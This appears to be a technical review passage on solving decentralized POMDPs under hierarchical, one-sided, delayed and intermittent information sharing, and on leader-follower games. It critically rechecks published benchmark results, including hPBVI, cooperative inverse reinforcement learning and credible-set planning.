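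Dibangoye and colleagues' FB-HSVI can do this because it keeps both the value of the best plan so far and an upper bound on the optimum. The remaining error is never more than the gap between them, and in their tests the algorithm stopped once the gap was below 0.01. However, Peralez and colleagues point out that FB-HSVI can't benefit from the stage tree because it doesn't rely on the linear functions $\beta$.

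### What the hierarchy saves, and what it doesn't

Let $m$ be the largest number of occupancy states sampled at any stage, and let $|U|$ and $|Z|$ be the largest numbers of actions and observations. Peralez and colleagues put the running time with the hierarchy at about

$$n\,T\,m^2\,|Z|^{nT}\,|U|^{1+n(T+1)},$$

and the time for an ordinary search through joint decision rules at about

$$T\,m^2\,|U|^{(|Z||U|)^{nT}}.$$

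Both expressions contain the factor $Tm^2$, the number of one-stage problems. Dividing by this factor gives the computation needed for one problem, which the table shows for two players with two actions and two observations.

| Stages | With the hierarchy | Searching joint decision rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 65,536 |
| 2 | 4,096 | about 10⁷⁷ |
| 3 | 65,536 | about 10¹²³³ |
| 30 | about 2 × 10³⁷ | a number with about 4 × 10³⁵ digits |

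The hierarchy removes only one of the two exponentials. In the remaining one, $n$ and $T$ are multiplied in the exponent, so adding players increases the number of steps exponentially, just as adding stages does. For ten players and 30 stages, the first expression gives about 10¹⁸⁵ steps per tree, more than any computer could carry out.

hPBVI, as Peralez and colleagues call their algorithm, nevertheless produced a plan for a problem of that size. It could do so because most histories in the test problem merge. In the two-player version of that problem, Dibangoye and colleagues never needed more than four joint histories after merging, however long the horizon. The recycling problem needed at most six. In a problem where what happened long ago still matters, the tree would grow roughly as the formula predicts.

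### Tests with two to ten players

Peralez and colleagues ran their tests over 30 stages, on one processor core with a 30-minute limit. They compared hPBVI with two other versions of point-based value iteration, one that lists all joint decision rules and one that uses an integer-programming solver for the search. They also ran A2C and independent Q-learning, the two learning methods from the later tests of oSARSA.

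Most of the problems are the same as in those tests. In the broadcast-channel problem, the players try to send packets over a shared channel, but only one packet can get through at each stage. If several players transmit at once, all their packets are lost. In the 3×3 grid problem, the players try to meet, although each can sense only their own position and moves sometimes fail.

| Problem | Players | Seconds: hPBVI | Seconds: integer programming | Value: hPBVI | Value: integer programming | Value: A2C | Value: Q-learning |
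|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 2 | 0.18 | 1.63 | 112.50 | 91.81 | 95.73 | 80.15 |
| Tiger | 3 | 1.05 | 141.72 | 262.50 | 218.81 | 167.16 | 255.99 |
| Tiger | 6 | 912.63 | out of time | 483.78 | – | 200.96 | −129.51 |
| Recycling | 4 | 0.19 | 835.96 | 310.07 | 283.05 | 181.25 | 153.03 |
| Recycling | 8 | 138.28 | out of time | 600.00 | – | 126.19 | 244.02 |
| Broadcast channel | 3 | 0.03 | 1.21 | 23.24 | 23.24 | 23.27 | 23.24 |
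| Broadcast channel | 10 | 139.82 | out of time | 27.75 | – | 12.25 | 24.84 |
| 3×3 grid | 2 | 0.61 | 1329.33 | 24.44 | 24.33 | 22.93 | 24.35 |
| Box-pushing | 2 | 0.66 | 24.58 | 675.46 | 576.30 | 180.11 | 614.60 |

hPBVI was about 135 times as fast as integer programming on the three-player tiger problem, about 2,200 times on the grid, and about 4,400 times with four recycling robots. It also handled larger teams. In the broadcast-channel problem, listing all the rules took too long with four players, and integer programming took too long with five. In the tiger problem, the two methods ran out of time with three and four players, respectively.

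It is less clear what the seconds measure. Peralez and colleagues label them as time per backup, but a 30-stage plan needs at least 30 backups, which would take about 70 minutes at 139.82 seconds each, more than twice the limit. In the text, they also describe the grid figures as the time each method needed to converge. The ratios are more trustworthy than the seconds because both methods' times have the same label.

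Part of the speed-up also seems to come from a slow baseline, the integer-programming version. FB-HSVI, published in 2016, took 456.6 seconds in total to solve the 30-stage grid without sharing, and its plan was worth 24.33. The integer-programming version took 1329.33 seconds to reach the same value with sharing. FB-HSVI solved the recycling problem in 1.13 seconds and the broadcast channel in 14. These comparisons are rough because the computers were different and the hierarchy gives the superior many more histories to plan for.

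The values are harder to interpret because the hierarchy changes the problem. Two tiger players who share in this way earn 112.50 in 30 stages, while the best plan oSARSA found for players who don't share earns 67.09 in 40 stages. The gap mostly reflects how much the extra information helps the team.

Peralez and colleagues write that hPBVI did better than the two learning methods on every problem except two, where it tied with one of them. Their table contains another exception, the three-player broadcast channel, where A2C scored 23.27 and hPBVI 23.24. The difference is tiny and may be an error in estimating A2C's value. If it is real, hPBVI missed the optimum on one of the easiest problems in the set.

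### Checking the values by hand

Peralez and colleagues designed the versions with more than two players for these tests, so there are few outside results to compare with. Some of the problems are simple enough to check directly, though.

In their tiger problem with $n$ players, listening costs 1 per player, and opening the right door earns 10 per player. If $n_w$ players open the wrong door, the team loses $100/n_w$, so the loss shrinks as more players make the same mistake. Consider a plan in which everybody listens at one stage and, at the next, everybody opens the door opposite the sound that player 1 heard. All the players know that sound, and it is right with probability 0.85. With three players, two stages earn on average

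$$-3+0.85\times 30-0.15\times\tfrac{100}{3}=17.5,$$

and 15 such rounds earn 262.5, exactly hPBVI's value. An even simpler plan is for everybody to open the left door at every stage without ever listening.

| Players | hPBVI | Listen, then follow player 1's sound | Always open the left door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 112.50 | 112.50 | −450.00 |
| 3 | 262.50 | 262.50 | −50.00 |
| 4 | 393.75 | 393.75 | 225.00 |
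| 6 | 483.78 | 637.50 | 650.00 |

For two, three and four players, hPBVI's values match those of the listening plan to the last digit. This plan does not use what players 2 to $n$ hear. It needs only one public signal, not a hierarchy, so the tiger results provide little evidence of how well the algorithm handles nested information.

With six players, the shared penalty is so small that listening is no longer worthwhile. Always opening the left door earns the team 650, about a third more than hPBVI's 483.78. If 912.63 seconds is the time per backup, the algorithm probably completed very little of its work before time ran out.

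The value for eight recycling robots also looks slightly too low. It equals 8 × 5 × 15 = 600, which is what the robots earn if they collect a large can together at every other stage and recharge in between. In the oSARSA tests of Peralez and colleagues, six and seven robots without sharing earned 26.5 each over ten stages, 1.5 more than this routine would give them. The same gain per robot would raise the total for eight robots to 612.

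For box-pushing, Koops and colleagues found policies without information sharing that earn 475.0 over 20 stages and 1209.8 over 50, a gain of about 24.5 per extra stage. At that rate, such policies would earn about 720 over 30 stages. Additional information can't lower a team's best achievable value, so hPBVI's 675.46 is probably at least 6 per cent below the optimum.

Peralez and colleagues conclude that their method scales up "without compromising optimality". The theorem guarantees this for a single stage with a fixed continuation. In experiments that computed whole plans in half an hour, backups were much faster, but some of the plans were clearly not optimal.

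### Work since 2024

No one seems to have independently repeated these experiments so far. Several later papers build on the same ideas for games between opponents. *An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs* (2026) extends choosing in sequence to zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (2026) also starts from a central planner and occupancy states, and identifies the very large space of decision rules as the remaining difficulty.

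Most newer solvers for teams do not rely on a hierarchy. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) presents a solver for large problems in which actions have predictable effects. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026), in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, give each player a small fixed memory instead of a full history and improve one player's policy at a time. Their method runs in time polynomial in the size of the model, but it guarantees only a person-by-person optimal result.

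To avoid poor equilibria, they make the players optimistic at first. In their example, two players earn 2 if both choose $a$, 6 if both choose $b$, and −10 if they differ. Suppose each starts by choosing $a$ with probability 0.9. Player 1 then expects 0.8 from $a$ and −8.4 from $b$, so ordinary improvement leads both players to $a$. Sinha and colleagues instead score an uncertain payoff $X$ by

$$\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda X}\big],$$

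which gives high payoffs extra weight when $\lambda$ is positive. With $\lambda=1$, the scores are about 1.9 for $a$ and 3.7 for $b$. Player 1 switches to $b$, player 2 follows, and the team earns 6. The algorithm gradually lowers $\lambda$, so that by the end the players are maximising their ordinary expected payoff.

Sinha and colleagues came close to the optimum on several standard test problems despite the limited memory, and larger memories improved the results. A team with hierarchical sharing is still a Dec-POMDP, so this method could be run on Peralez and colleagues' problems. A direct comparison would be informative.

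## Which other information patterns can be ordered this way

The stage tree works for a ranked team because, whenever the planner picks a player's action, that player knows everything that the earlier players in the tree know. Any team that meets this condition at a given stage can use the same tree. Write $o^i$ for player $i$'s history at that stage. It must be possible to number the players so that

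$$o^1=f_1(o^2),\qquad o^2=f_2(o^3),\qquad\dots,\qquad o^{n-1}=f_{n-1}(o^n)$$

for some functions $f_i$. The planner then picks actions in the order 1 to $n$.

The proof uses nothing else about the players, so it doesn't matter who is in charge. A manager who reads all of a clerk's notes comes after the clerk in the tree. If the clerk reads all of the manager's notes, and also meets customers whom the manager never sees, the manager comes first but can still be in charge. The numbering can change from one stage to the next, because the planner builds a new tree for each stage. If only one player has private information, putting that player last is enough, however many others there are.

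### One-sided sharing

Xie, Dibangoye and Buffet (2020), in *Optimally Solving Two-Agent Decentralized POMDPs Under One-Sided Information Sharing*, worked out the two-player case before Peralez and colleagues extended it to $n$ ranked players. Neither player sees the hidden state, but player 2 sees everything that player 1 observes and does. (Xie and colleagues number the players the other way round.)

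Both players know player 1's history, so the planner can plan separately for each version of it. Player 2's own information remains uncertain. Xie and colleagues prove that the planner can summarise it by a *belief occupancy state*, the probability of each belief that player 2 might hold about the hidden state. Player 2 then needs only a rule that maps beliefs to actions. The rule may change with the public history, but it need not distinguish between private histories that lead to the same belief.

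If $s(b)$ is the probability that player 2 holds belief $b$, and $Q$ is the value of a pair of actions under the stored continuation, a backup computes

$$\max_{u^1}\sum_b s(b)\,\max_{u^2}Q(b,u^1,u^2).$$

This is the two-player stage tree with a single history for player 1. The algorithm's running time is proportional to the product of the numbers of beliefs, joint actions and joint observations. To keep the running time that low, the algorithm stores only the current best joint policy and replaces part of it when a backup finds an improvement.

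Xie and colleagues put this backup into *heuristic search value iteration*, which uses upper and lower bounds and is also the basis of FB-HSVI. They compared this version with two others that keep many continuations and choose whole decision rules, one by listing them and the other by integer programming. The tests covered ten stages, with a time limit of about five hours. Each entry shows the time in seconds and the lower bound reached.

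| Problem | Ordered backup | Listing all rules | Integer programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 2.3 s, 37.50 | 491.5 s, 37.50 | 17,916 s, 37.50 |
| Recycling | 0.016 s, 32.07 | 0.81 s, 32.19 | 212 s, 32.19 |
| Box-pushing | 1.07 s, 228.035 | 4,883 s, 228.067 | 18,196 s, 210.155 |
| Mars rovers | 27.8 s, 26.548 | 13,196 s, 26.572 | 19,046 s, 26.555 |

The ordered backup was 50 to several thousand times faster, but its plans were not always the best. To save memory, this version keeps only the last few steps of the public history (seven for the tiger problem and one or two for the others), which can make its bounds wrong. When it kept fewer steps on the tiger problem, the lower bound sometimes exceeded the upper bound. On box-pushing and the Mars rovers, the two bounds met, which would normally prove that the plan is optimal, yet the slower method that lists all rules found plans worth slightly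 more. Xie and colleagues write that keeping one step was enough to find the optimum on every problem except the tiger, but the results in their own table contradict this for box-pushing, the Mars rovers and recycling.

In the tiger problem, the plan of listening and then following player 1's sound earns 37.5 over ten stages. This matches the value that the algorithm of Peralez and colleagues found for a ranked team of two players. The method that lists all rules proves that two players with one-sided sharing can't do better.

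### A human who knows the goal and a robot that does not

In one important special case, the better-informed player knows everything. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models *value alignment*, the problem of getting a machine to pursue what people want, as a game between a human and a robot who receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter $\theta$ that represents what the human wants. The human knows $\theta$ and the robot doesn't, but both see the state of the world and each other's actions. In the stage tree, the robot is player 1 and the human is player 2.

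Solving a Dec-POMDP is NEXP-hard in general, but here the only private information is $\theta$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the common-information approach to reduce the game to a POMDP for a single planner, with $\theta$ as the hidden part of the state. At least one optimal pair of policies depends only on the state of the world and the robot's belief about $\theta$.

In one of their examples, the human makes two office items, and then the robot makes many more. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. The human can make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot can make 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. Suppose the robot plans to answer two staples with 90 staples, one of each with 50 of each, and two paperclips with 90 paperclips. The table shows the total reward for each choice the human could make.

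| θ | Two staples | One of each | Two paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 55.20 | 51.00 | 36.80 |
| 0.49 | 46.92 | 51.00 | 45.08 |
| 0.70 | 27.60 | 51.00 | 64.40 |

When $\theta$ is 0.49, a human who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1. The robot would then make 90 staples. By making one of each instead, the human gives up 0.02 but gets the robot to make 50 of each, which raises the total by about 4. In the best equilibrium, the human makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55). Ordinary *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a machine infers a person's goal from behaviour, usually assumes that the person acts as if alone, so it would misinterpret this choice.

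The planner can fill in each row of this table separately. The robot's plan has to be the same for every $\theta$, because the robot can't see $\theta$, but once that plan is fixed, the human's best action for one value of $\theta$ doesn't depend on what the human would do for another. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build this into the Bellman equation. Let $u^R$ be the robot's action now and $v(u^H)$ the plan it follows after seeing the human do $u^H$. The value of the whole plan in state $x$ is

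$$\alpha(x,\theta)=r(x,\theta)+\gamma\max_{u^H}\sum_y p(y\mid x,u^H,u^R)\,\alpha_{v(u^H)}(y,\theta).$$

Before this change, the planner had to choose an action for the robot and a rule for the human that assigns an action to every $\theta$. With $|\Theta|$ possible parameters, that gave $|U^H|^{|\Theta|}|U^R|$ options. Now there are only $|U^R|$, and Malik and colleagues prove that the result is still optimal.

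They tested the method on a kitchen problem in which the human wants one of several recipes. With two ingredients, each player has three actions, since doing nothing is also allowed.

| Recipes | Planner's options before | Planner's options after | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 4.45 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 81 | 3 | 394.5 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | 243 | 3 | out of memory | 0.16 s |
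| 6 | 2,187 | 3 | out of memory | 0.31 s |

With three recipes, the modified update was about 3,500 times as fast as the standard update. Adding ingredients slows it more than adding recipes does, because the robot's plan needs a response to each of the human's actions. With three ingredients, the modified update took five seconds, while the standard update hadn't finished after two hours.

In some solutions, the human's actions teach the robot what the human wants. In a game with two recipes, the robot starts with the meat, which both recipes need. A human who wants soup then adds tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing. Adding bread would work just as well for the sandwich if the robot expected that signal, so the two need a convention, like the removal workers with two equally good doors. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the reduction is limited because it assumes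 somebody can program both players to follow an agreed policy, which nobody can do with a real person.

Malik and colleagues also replace the maximum over $u^H$ with an average, to allow for humans who usually but not always choose well. When the human tried to teach, the robot and human still made the right recipe more than 90 per cent of the time. When the human acted as though alone, they succeeded about 70 per cent of the time if the human made no mistakes and about 40 per cent if the human did.

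The proof of optimality does not carry over to such humans, because improving one of the human's options can lower the average payoff. Suppose the human chooses between an option worth 10 and one worth 0, with probability proportional to $e^{Q/2}$, where $Q$ is an option's value. The average payoff is 9.93. If the robot finds a better response to the bad option and raises its value to 1, the human picks it more often and the average falls to 9.90. A planner that discards every continuation that looks worse can therefore discard the best one.

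### Knowing what the people who affect you knew

Ordering compares what players know when they act at the same stage, while much of control theory compares what they know at different times. An information structure is *quasi-classical* (Hans Witsenhausen's term) or *partially nested* (Yu-Chi Ho and K'ai-Ching Chu's term, 1972) if a player whose observations depend on somebody's earlier action also knows everything that person knew when acting. The definition counts the same player at two different stages as two decision-makers. The structure is *strictly* quasi-classical if the later player also knows the earlier action.

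Nesting removes the reason to signal. In the hat game, Alice's withdrawal matters partly because Bob learns from it how the coin fell. If Bob already knew everything Alice knew, he would learn nothing new from her action, and she could choose it for its direct effects alone. Ho and Chu used this to show that in nested teams with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, the best decision rules are linear and can be computed directly. Witsenhausen had found in 1968 that without nesting, a nonlinear rule can beat every linear one, even with only two decisions.

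In delayed sharing with a lag of one stage, a player's action can affect what a teammate sees at the next stage, but by then the teammate has learned what the player knew, so the structure is nested. With a lag of two stages, the teammate can see the effect of the action before learning what the player knew, so the structure is no longer nested.

Neither property implies the other:

| Team | Ordered within each stage | Nested over time |
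|---|---|---|
| Hat game (Alice acts, then Bob) | yes | no |
| Two private signals, one simultaneous decision | no | yes |
| Everybody shares everything one stage late | no | yes |
| Platoon in which no vehicle affects those ahead | yes | yes |

Ordering makes a single backup easier, and nesting simplifies what the planner must remember between backups. In a strictly nested team, under some further conditions, the common information determines the probability of each hidden state and each piece of private information, whatever rules the players followed earlier. The planner can then run backward induction over the common information without a separate calculation for every possible past plan.

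But each step of that induction contains a one-stage team problem. With a one-stage delay, each player has a latest observation that the other lacks, and finding their best joint rule is NP-hard in general. A team could avoid this difficulty by passing player 1's observations to player 2 immediately and player 2's to player 1 one stage later. That arrangement is both ordered and nested. At each step, the planner would pick player 1's action and then one action for each of player 2's possible latest observations.

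Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, used sharing to obtain planning and learning algorithms that run in *quasi-polynomial* time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. In their March 2026 article, Liu and colleagues extend this to teams that also decide what to share and pay for each message. They split each stage into a communication step and a control step. Their main results on hardness explain why they need so many conditions:

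- If the structure without the extra messages is not quasi-classical, finding a nearly optimal policy is PSPACE-hard, even when the players' pooled observations say a good deal about the state.
- If the decision to send a message may depend on private information, the problem is NP-hard even for quasi-classical teams, because sending or withholding the message becomes a signal.

The decision about what to send therefore depends only on what everybody already knows, although the message itself can contain private information. When a later player knows what an earlier one knew but not what the earlier one did, the earlier player's action is added to the shared information. This doesn't change the optimal value, since the later player can work out the action from the earlier one's information and decision rule. The resulting algorithms run in quasi-polynomial time for several sharing patterns,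 but only if the one-stage team problems are easy to solve, and some of the patterns need extra assumptions to guarantee that.

In experiments, Liu and colleagues started from one-stage delayed sharing and let the players buy earlier access to information. On a ten-stage tiger problem with rescaled rewards, the average payoff after message costs was 3.31 with no purchases, 3.37 at a price of 0.1, 3.69 at a price of 0.01, and 3.87 when all sharing was free. On a small grid problem, also over ten stages, the team earned 0.73 without extra messages and 1.03 with low-cost ones, but only 0.15 with full free sharing. More information can't lower the best achievable payoff, so the learning algorithm must have failed to find a good policy when sharing was free.

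### Teams that are sometimes in contact

Real teams can also lose contact because of their own actions, as when an aircraft may have to fly into an area where its radio is jammed. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* models this by giving each player a random time until it can next communicate, which may depend on the state and on the players' actions. The model's special cases include permanent silence, constant contact, messages that reduce the team's payoff, and delays of any fixed length. Because it includes permanent silence, the model is as hard to solve as a Dec-POMDP in the worst case.

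In its largest example, aircraft and boats move patients to hospitals. Over seven stages, the optimal plan is worth 3.27 without contact, 6.36 with occasional contact and 6.62 with constant contact. Over six stages, the three values are within 0.02 of each other. In a firefighting problem, occasional contact adds no value, and in box-pushing it is as good as constant contact.

The tiger problem lets us compare several information patterns on the same rewards. These are the optimal values over ten stages, from this article and from Xie and colleagues.

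| What the players know | Value |
|---|---|
| Only their own sounds | 15.18 |
| Everything, but only when in contact | 34.72 |
| Player 2 also knows what player 1 heard | 37.50 |
| Both know everything either has heard | 60.51 |
| Both see the tiger | 200.00 |

One-sided sharing closes about half the gap between silence and full sharing. The order of the two middle rows depends on how often the players are in contact.

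### When each player knows something the other doesn't

Suppose two players each toss a coin and see only their own result. They then say "yes" or "no" at the same time. They earn 10 if their answers differ after two heads or match after any other result.

If player 1 moves first in the tree, chance reveals player 2's coin after player 1's coin and answer, and player 2 picks whichever answer wins. Backward induction therefore gives a value of 10, and it gives the same value if player 2 moves first. But no pair of decision rules earns 10. To win whenever at least one coin shows tails, the players need player 1's answer after tails to match both of player 2's answers, and player 2's answer after tails to match both of player 1's. All four answers are then the same, so the players lose after two heads. The best they can do is 7.5, for instance by always saying "yes".

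The trees are wrong because the second player's choice depends on the first player's coin, which the second player never sees. Showing player 1's coin to player 2 fixes this, even if player 1 never sees player 2's coin. Player 1 then always says "yes", player 2 says "no" if both coins are heads and "yes" otherwise, and the team earns 10.

Without any sharing, the planner must again list whole decision rules for one of the players, and it can no longer use the shorter summary of the players' knowledge that one-sided sharing allowed. Xie and colleagues point out that once the less-informed player has private observations, both players' policies depend on full histories.

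### Two clerks, one manager and slow reports

Peralez and colleagues suggest extending their method to tree-shaped hierarchies, like the many organisations in which several people report to the same manager. Suppose two clerks each pass everything they know to a manager but nothing to each other. The manager goes last, and the planner can pick the manager's action separately for each history. Neither clerk can be placed before the other, because each knows something the other doesn't.

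The hierarchy doesn't remove this difficulty. If the manager has nothing to decide, the clerks could be playing the coin game or any other one-stage team problem for two players, so the problem is NP-hard in general. It is still easier than a problem with no hierarchy. The planner can list one clerk's rules and, for each rule, pick the actions of the other clerk and then the manager one history at a time. If each clerk has four histories and two actions, the planner lists 16 rules instead of 256 pairs of rules, and never has to list the manager's rules.

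Reversing the tree, so that information flows from the head office to the departments, can help more. Suppose two departments both read the head office's bulletin, but neither sees the other's files. If the team's payoff is a sum of one term per department, each depending only on that department's action and the head office's, the planner can solve each department's problem separately for each action of the head office. If the payoff depends on how the departments' actions combine, the planner must again consider the departments together.

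Even a single chain of command needs its reports to arrive on time. If a clerk's latest observation reaches the manager one stage late, the clerk acts on something the manager doesn't yet know. The planner must then choose a rule that gives the clerk an action for every possible sequence of observations still on its way to the manager. With two actions and two possible observations per stage, there are 4 such rules for a delay of one stage and about 4.3 billion for a delay of five. The number depends on the delay, not on how long the team has been working, so a short delay may be manageable.

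Passing everything upward also uses resources. The team should give up no more for a message than the message adds to the value of the best plan. In the two-signal game, it added either nothing or 2.0, depending on the penalty for a split.

### A leader and a follower with different payoffs

All these patterns keep the common payoff. *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (Dibangoye, Le Marre and colleagues, 2025) drops it. A leader commits to a policy, and a follower who knows that policy chooses their own best response, breaking ties in the leader's favour. Game theorists call the result a *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*. Both players see the state of the world, so private observations of it aren't the source of the difficulty.

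Suppose the follower can stop, which gives both players 1, or continue. If the follower continues, the leader can share, which gives both 2, or grab, which gives the leader 3 and the follower 0. By backward induction the leader would grab, so the follower stops and both get 1. If the leader commits to sharing, the follower continues and both get 2. The leader does better still by committing to a coin toss between sharing and grabbing. The follower then expects 1 from either stopping or continuing, and continues because it breaks ties in the leader's favor, so the leader gets 2.5 on average.

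The leader's best choice at the last node therefore depends on how it affects the follower's earlier decision. Backward induction ignores this effect. This is safe with a common payoff, because the leader's best action at that node also makes continuing most attractive to the follower.

Dibangoye and colleagues recover a Bellman equation by enlarging the state. For a given set of leader's rules so far, they keep one occupancy state for each way the follower might have responded, and call the collection a *credible set*. If $C$ is such a set and $T(C,a^L)$ the set that follows when the leader adds the decision rule $a^L$, then

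$$V_t(C)=\max_{a^L}V_{t+1}\big(T(C,a^L)\big).$$

The planner uses the rewards only at the end. It finds the occupancy states in the final set with the highest total for the follower, then picks one of those with the highest total for the leader. In the example, suppose the leader grabs with probability $p$. The final set then contains two cases. If the follower stopped, both players' totals are 1. If the follower continued, the leader's total is $2+p$ and the follower's is $2-2p$. The follower continues as long as $p$ is at most ½, so the leader's best choice is $p=½$.

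The planner can't drop a response earlier just because it looks bad for the follower, since a later promise by the leader may make it attractive. It can drop one only if another response leads to the same probabilities for the current state and has given both players at least as much so far. Even so, the sets can grow quickly, and Dibangoye and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard if the leader can't randomise or remember the past.

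In a six-stage centipede game, planning over credible sets gave the leader a payoff of 4.67, compared with 1 under ordinary backward induction. On the problems where both players had the same payoff, the two methods found the same values. For six stages of the broadcast channel, backward induction took 0.09 seconds and planning over credible sets took 208.6 seconds.
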